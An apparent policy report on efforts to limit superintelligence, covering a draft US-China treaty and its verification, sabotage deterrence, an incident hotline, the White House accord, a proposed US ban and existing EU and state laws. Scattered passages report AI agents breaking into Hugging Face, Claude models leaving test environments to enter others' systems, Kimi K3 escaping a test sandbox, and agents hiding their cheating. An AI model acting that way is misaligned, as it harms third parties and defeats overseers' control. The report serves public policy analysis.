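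They would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that if only compute were limited, research could still lead to superintelligence. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the limits, and its director could make urgent changes for 30 days without the council's approval. The council would also approve challenge inspections, short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The draft seems to let either country block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a safer rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote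 to stop it.

Members would deny countries outside the treaty AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could impose sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. These penalties give other countries a strong reason to join, but they also support the complaint that two powers would decide what everyone else may build. Other members could attend some council meetings by invitation but would have no vote unless the council admitted them.

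No government is ready to sign this agreement, so Scher and colleagues propose introducing it in stages. Countries would start with confidence-building and transparency measures, then add restrictions as political support grew. Arms control has usually developed this way. The drawback is that AI chips would keep spreading and algorithms improving in the meantime.

Delay would also make the treaty more intrusive. Once a company has trained an AI that can largely automate AI research, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, so a treaty signed now might need tighter controls on existing models than Scher and colleagues planned.

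The treaty's proponents acknowledge drawbacks such as lost benefits and leaked secrets, and they also expect losses for the AI industry and financial markets. They admit that a country that abandoned the treaty could move quickly if existing chips were left in place. If members dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people could no longer use most of today's AI.

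They argue that the powers needed to track chips and researchers threaten freedom less than the present course, which could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good answer to someone who favors an unregulated race, but it is less convincing to someone who favors strict national laws. Such laws could also limit the power of those few people, without restricting what researchers may study.

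### How inspectors would check, and what they could miss

Verification starts with chips because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Finding the millions already sold would be harder. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting and electricity data with the work of intelligence agencies. They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, since each country would assume that the other was hiding chips.

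After finding the chips, inspectors would have to determine whether they were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually let inspectors check this remotely. Until such devices exist, inspectors would need continuous physical access to data centers, which both the US and Chinese governments would be reluctant to grant.

A cluster large enough for frontier training would be hard to hide, because it needs about as much electricity as a city. But the treaty's limits are so low that much smaller clusters could break them. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% of their rated speed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The last column applies that rate for three years, which cuts the compute needed by a factor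 of 27.

| Hidden chips | Approximate cost in 2025 | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match that model after three years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 5 years | 68 days |
| 160 | $5 million | 6 months | 7 days |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 18 days | 16 hours |

A government could easily afford 1,600 chips, and with cooling they would use roughly 2 megawatts of power, no more than many factories. Inspectors would probably miss some clusters of that size. This would be tolerable at first, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be far weaker than today's best. But if algorithms kept improving, the same hidden cluster would become more dangerous every year, and eventually even a legal cluster of 16 chips might be dangerous.

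Algorithms also improve in unpredictable jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A discovery like that can fit in a short document, and no satellite could detect it, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews with researchers, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough to keep track of.

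Secret projects have been detected through their staff before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But if AI takes over most AI research, a secret project will need far fewer people, so there will be fewer researchers whose absence others could notice and fewer potential whistleblowers. Verification would then depend even more on finding the chips.

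### Missiles and germs

The United States and the Soviet Union thoroughly verified one major nuclear agreement. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they destroyed 2,692 missiles within four years. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left the plant. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

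Biological arms control went much worse. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons program, which employed tens of thousands of people under cover of civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the program's scale only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Some Soviet officials had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, as players in an assurance game might when they cannot verify what the others are doing.

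The difference is partly in what inspectors have to look for. A missile is large and has one purpose, while a laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a weapon. Large AI data centers are relatively easy to find and count, like missiles, but research on algorithms is more like biology, since an experiment that makes a medical model more efficient might also help someone build a superintelligence.

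The missile treaty was also easier to accept because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so hiding a few banned missiles would not have changed the balance of power. A single hidden superintelligence might change it, so an AI treaty would have to meet a higher standard. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left it to do the same. Scher and colleagues point out that with superintelligence, even one such exception could be catastrophic.

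### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States that can't agree on inspections might still restrain one another by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state came close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that states, knowing this, would not try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang works at Meta.

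"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe steps a rival could take to stop a superintelligence project. The rival would start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or damage its chips. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers. To avoid a wider war, the paper recommends that governments make these steps clear in advance and build data centers far from cities.

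In the first payoff table, sabotage would lower the reward for racing alone. If successful sabotage left the racer with 40 instead of 100, a chance of success above 50% would make holding back the better choice. Unlike a treaty, the threat of sabotage requires no trust. It is also somewhat credible, since saboteurs used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010.

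However, Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor may even have backfired. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concluded that the attack led Iraq to start a secret and much more determined weapons program. A government whose AI project was attacked could respond in the same way, by hiding the next one underground or spreading it across many sites.

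Critics of deterrence have focused on what rivals would need to know about each other. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments would struggle to see how close another country was to superintelligence, and might miss a breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clearer red lines and better monitoring than the original proposal offers.

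Vague red lines don't necessarily make deterrence fail, since nuclear deterrence worked with them too. Timing is a more serious problem. A nuclear power can wait until after an attack to retaliate, but a country sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before superintelligence exists, on uncertain evidence, and could start a war over a project that was never going to succeed. If AI research sped up sharply, there might be only weeks in which an attack was both justified and still useful.

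Deterrence by sabotage also does not protect against a gradual loss of control that no rival recognizes as a bid for dominance. It seems most useful as support for an agreement, which is why Scher and colleagues include disruption in their treaty. Inspections would make a false alarm less likely, and the threat of disruption would make cheating less attractive.

### Whether China would build it anyway

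Many opponents of a limit say that if the United States does not build superintelligence, China will. For that to be true, China would have to want superintelligence, be able to build it, and keep going even if the United States had verifiably stopped.

Official Chinese documents treat loss of control over AI as a serious risk. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the subject to a safety framework issued under the country's internet regulator in September 2024, which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. A year later, the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, it issued joint guidelines requiring developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior.

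President Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". He repeated this to Trump in Shenzhen in November and asked for closer coordination on AI security, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

None of this commits China to a limit. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei's call had included a warning about the danger of a Chinese lead, so Beijing may have been rejecting the rivalry more than the slowdown. But some Chinese companies want superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as the company's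 ultimate goal in September 2025.

Official American statements would give Chinese leaders at least as much reason for suspicion. At the same Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead. A Chinese official could therefore cite the president to argue that the United States will build superintelligence if China does not. Each country's argument for racing rests partly on the other's behavior, as the first payoff table would predict.

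China's ability to build superintelligence is easier to study, although the estimates seem to conflict:

- Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.
- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.
- Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026).
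- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% in October.

The figures in months and the percentages can both be right. If one model scores 97% on a test and another scores 2.7% lower, the second gets about 94.4% and makes nearly twice as many mistakes. When both scores are near 100%, a small difference can represent many months of work. CAISI and China Daily belong to rival governments, and each chose the measure that favors its own side. Epoch AI's estimate is more useful for judging how long a US pause could last.

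If the United States stopped alone, Chinese developers would probably catch up within about a year. Scher and colleagues expect it to take about six months. To build superintelligence, however, they would have to go beyond today's models. Chinese companies can currently learn from American models and published research, but once they caught up, they would have to make further advances on their own.

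They would also be short of chips. Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own, and that it had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy under license (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent has an interest in making the export controls look successful, and the small number of orders could also mean China needs American chips less than the US government thinks.

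However, a country can be dangerous without leading in AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the best models at hacking. In August, the model got around the restrictions of a British test environment. American safety rules would not prevent an accident with a Chinese model like this one.

The argument about China is therefore a good one against a long American halt with no agreement, but a poor one against a verified limit on both countries, because nobody has tested whether China would refuse such a limit. Amodei wants the United States to pursue both coordination with China and export controls, but those aims may conflict. Export controls lengthen the American lead, which leaves more time for a slowdown, but they also give Chinese leaders reason to see a proposed limit as another way to hold their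 country back.

### The incident hotline

The two governments have taken a much smaller step. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The United States and China used different terms when they announced their agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. Despite the American term, the agreement does not single out superintelligence in the usual sense.

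The agreement also contains no limit on what either country may build. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Exchanging test methods could build some trust, but it would not show either country what the other was training.

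After that meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action that uses AI. This addresses an urgent danger, but neither country could easily check whether a person in the other's command center was making decisions or just approving an AI system's output.

A hotline could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the Chinese government might have concluded that the US government was responsible. US officials could have corrected this with a prompt call, but only if they had known what was happening. In the real attack, OpenAI did not link the break-in to its agents until nine days later. How soon officials can use the hotline therefore depends on how quickly companies detect what their agents are doing and report it to the government.

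The governments also have to decide when to use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Existing lines between the two countries have failed simply because one side would not talk. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

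The United States and the Soviet Union had more success. They agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

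## What governments have agreed or proposed

No country has yet passed a law against superintelligence, and the hotline between Washington and Beijing does not restrict what either government builds. The United States has a voluntary accord with six companies, and two members of Congress have proposed a ban. Britain wants an international agreement on human control of AI. The European Union, California and New York have passed binding laws for frontier AI companies, but these laws do not prohibit building a superintelligence.

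### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six technology executives joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The title uses "Super Intelligence" in the government's new sense of AI in general, and the text concerns any company that trains and deploys frontier models. It fills one page, with a second for the signatures. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, such companies should set up four layers of control and audit:

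1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
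4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The line about hacking reflects the events of the summer. Besides OpenAI's incidents, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident.

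The accord has no legal force. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a voluntary "statement of principles". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might later make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations".

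A company that broke its promises could still face legal action, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public and has punished some for breaking their own promises about privacy and security. But no one can prove that a company broke a promise unless the promise is fairly definite, and "robust internal controls" is too vague. Trump also did not seem to have the FTC in mind. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and left out the FTC.

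None of the four layers limits how capable an AI system can be. A signatory could train a superintelligence and still comply if its controls recorded what the system could do, the auditor confirmed that the controls worked, and the board read the reports. It would fail to comply only if its own directors decided that the system's abilities were a problem to fix.

An earlier voluntary pledge went further on this point. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own threshold and nobody could enforce the pledge, but the companies did accept that there were models they should not build. The accord provides for better checks, since it calls for outside auditors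 and a board committee.

Much of the accord describes what the companies already do. Leading laboratories already had controls against cyberattacks, but these did not stop the attack on Hugging Face (Deutscher, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, 2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of such incidents will grow as models improve (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

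The signatories disagree with the administration about what comes next. Amodei and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it as complete and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump said that about ten people would oversee the enterprise. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Officials could use such a group to press companies in private, which may achieve more than the accord's wording suggests, but outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it had. The administration had already agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models with the largest companies in August.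 It kept the rules private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announced on September 3 and unveiled on September 23, would prohibit any person or organization from developing or deploying superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting a ban, but the bill's prohibition would be permanent, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A later Congress could still repeal the ban.

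In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal:

- The system has capabilities that "match or exceed" those of people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to have them.
- The system is capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

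The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It includes systems that only match people, which are closer to AGI, and it requires ability in "a broad range" of tasks rather than nearly all of them. Press accounts have obscured this difference. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a system that "exceeds" human ability, which would make the ban narrower.

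The definition also does not specify which people a model has to match, so it is unclear whether it covers models already on sale, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

| What "match or exceed" could mean | Would the strongest models on sale qualify? |
|---|---|
| As good as an average adult at many intellectual tasks | Yes |
| As good as a skilled professional at many intellectual tasks | Probably |
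| As good as a skilled professional at nearly all of them | Probably not, since none met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work |
| Better than the best experts at nearly all of them | No |

The first two readings fit the wording best. AI already proves major theorems, breaks into computer networks and writes most of a company's code, which is a broad range. On either reading, selling today's best models would be a crime, and a new federal agency would supervise their destruction. The sponsors probably don't intend this. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs.

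The phrase about easy modification widens the ban further. Users can easily turn a chatbot into an agent, so a regulator would have to judge a model by everything people might readily build around it. This is a sensible safety measure, because a ban that covered only the bare model would be simple to evade, but it would make the law's reach harder to predict.

The second definition is better targeted. It resembles the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, though it requires only the ability to disempower humanity, not to destroy it. No model on sale is known to have that ability. However, nobody can safely test for it, so inspectors would have to infer it from lesser skills such as hacking and deception.

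The bill covers some of those skills separately. Roll Call reports that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the part about deception would cover almost every chatbot on sale, because any of them can write a convincing lie on request. Congress could limit it to models that deceive their overseers without being told to. That narrower version would still have covered the agents that tried to hide their cheating in July, which ran on models that OpenAI was testing and selling.

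Precise definitions matter more than usual because the penalties are severe. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which generally means forced dissolution. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person could not tell what it forbids, and an engineer at a frontier AI company could not be sure whether the first definition already applied to a recently released model.

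Unlike the product liability that Sacks prefers, these penalties could apply before any disaster, and a company could not treat dissolution as a business expense.

### The pause and the new department

The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting a project and get approval before releasing the result. With advice from a board of independent experts, the department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade shutdown.

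Developers cannot yet reliably remove a capability from a model. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, but it often keeps the underlying skill, and users have repeatedly found ways to access it. A strict department might therefore have to reject many models it was meant to repair.

The pause has no fixed length. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire many specialists, whom AI companies pay far more than the government does. New federal rules usually take another year or longer. The pause could plausibly last two years, much longer than the average of seven months by which Chinese developers have trailed American ones.

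A president could also legally prolong the pause by leaving the department half-staffed, or end it by appointing a secretary to issue weak rules at once.

Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders and Casar say the domestic pause would end when American rules were ready, regardless of what China was doing. Congress could address the objection by making the length of the pause depend partly on whether other countries joined.

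### Who supports the bill, and its prospects

Fortune reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. These employees' support shows little about what their colleagues think.

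Some groups that share the sponsors' fears withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi.

The bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, which had failed to agree on much weaker rules. It will expire when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Casar leads the party's progressive wing and would still have to persuade the rest of the party. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

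A law closer to Amodei's five principles might win more votes. It could also include the most useful idea in the Sanders and Casar bill, which is to require companies to get permission both before starting a dangerous project and before selling the product.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), he warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the use of AI for public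 benefit.

Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Des Browne proposed the opposite order, with a ban at home first and a coalition afterwards. Browne's order would let Britain cite its own ban in negotiations, while Burnham's avoids driving AI companies out of Britain over rules that the United States and China might never adopt.

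The G20 is a reasonable place to seek an agreement, because the United States, China, India and the European Union all belong to it. But it works by consensus, its declarations are not binding, and Trump told Xi in November that he opposed global rules on AI. Britain's record is mixed. It persuaded the United States and China to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, but in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

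Human control may be the easiest principle to agree on, since Xi has said almost the same thing as Burnham. But it could commit governments to very little, because a government could endorse it and keep funding a superintelligence that it believed it could control. The compact would begin to affect that decision if it required governments to ban something specific, such as AI research that no person directs, and gave inspectors a way to check compliance.

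### The appeals at the United Nations

Heads of AI companies also took their calls for restraint to the United Nations in September 2026. In his speech to the General Assembly, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Fortune noted that his resistance to government oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk. But within a week, Amodei and Musk signed his accord.

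The United Nations could do little with such an appeal. The General Assembly can recommend rules for companies but cannot impose them, and in 2025 it had already created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Security Council can bind countries, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The executives therefore needed to persuade the two governments whose companies are competing to build superintelligent AI, and the General Assembly gave them publicity for that effort.

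### The laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

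Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. This is the one power European officials have that comes close to a veto, but it only governs access to the European market. A company could train a superintelligence in Texas, use it only for its own research and avoid most of the act's requirements.

Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice, which comes closer than the act to limiting capability. Companies that sign the code must assess risks including loss of control, and may continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

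California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They also have to send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, which most product laws don't cover. The act protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

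The 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a delay like that would not count toward the 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Legislators first passed a stronger version, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They dropped that rule in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, who wanted the law to resemble California's. The rule would have let New York block a model's release, but not its development.

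For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum fine, $1 million per violation, would be about ten minutes of revenue. Such a company may well worry more about bad publicity than about the California fine.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. In June, OpenAI proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). That would extend the same duties nationwide, but a federal version of a transparency law would not limit AI capability any more than the state version does.

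Older laws apply to AI companies too. Duball reports that a class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud law through the Hugging Face attack, and that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy is no defense. If they win, companies will have a stronger reason to contain their agents. But the court would be compensating people for a break-in, and would have no reason to decide how capable the next model may be.

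The table compares these measures as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing by law; calls for controls and audits | Six companies, morally | Company staff, boards and outside auditors | No set penalty |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI until rules exist | Any person or organization under US law | A new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
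| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Still to be negotiated; principles on human control | G20 members that agree | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU AI Act | Sale of powerful models without risk management | Developers that supply the EU market | European Commission | Fines up to 3% of revenue or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
| California's frontier AI act | Secrecy about safety plans and incidents | Frontier developers, above all those with revenue over $500 million | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
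| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | Large frontier developers | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

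## What experts and the public want

A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people everywhere, but hardly any of them have had a say in whether a company builds one. In Hardin's announcement, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

### The argument from consent

A surgeon may not operate without the patient's permission, even if the operation would probably help. By the same principle, a company should not expose eight billion people to a serious risk of death that they have not accepted. People can make this argument whether they put the risk at 5% or 90%.

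Individual consent can't be the standard, because a single refusal would stop any project. Societies often impose risks without asking each person, as they do with people who live under flight paths. Governments justify such risks by keeping them tiny and by making rules that voters can change. Neither justification yet applies to superintelligence, since many AI researchers put the risk at several percent or more and no legislature has approved it.

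Refusing to build superintelligence also harms people without their consent. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, some patients would die because of a ban. One reply is that creating a new danger is worse than failing to rescue people from an old one. That works for a company that chooses not to build, but less well for a government that stops others from attempting the rescue. A better reply is that a society that waits can still decide to build later, though this doesn't help the people who die in the meantime. The argument from consent therefore supports a public decision before anyone builds a superintelligence, and the public could decide in favor of building it.

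It is hard to say which public should decide whether to build superintelligent AI. Developers know the most, but nobody elected them and they stand to profit. A national government has a mandate only from its own citizens. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and Americans and Chinese together about a fifth, so an agreement between their governments would leave out most of the people at risk. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a veto, one government could block any decision. Approval by a large majority of countries would be more practical, although many of their governments are not elected.

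*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's rules forbid its models from resisting shutdown. No comparable rule makes a company stop when the public objects. In September 2026, Microsoft AI invited six weeks of public comment on a draft code of conduct for its models, but such comments don't bind a company.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. The survey received responses in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals. The research group AI Impacts had invited about 20,000, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven took part.

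Researchers who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but those rates don't show what the people who didn't respond thought. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed that someone would build such AI.

The survey put the danger in four ways.

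| What researchers estimated | Number who answered | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
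| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median estimate was higher for extinction through loss of control of AI than for extinction from AI by any route, although the first can't be more likely because it is included in the second. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that the estimates are rough impressions.

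Answers also varied widely. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean for the first question to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Still, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and more than half thought other people's fears about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

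Other groups give very different answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put it at 0.38%. Neither figure includes disempowerment. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50% on a question similar to the first in the table.

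Knowing how AI works does not make someone good at predicting its progress. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, but in a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts had given it only a 30% chance of doing so by 2040.

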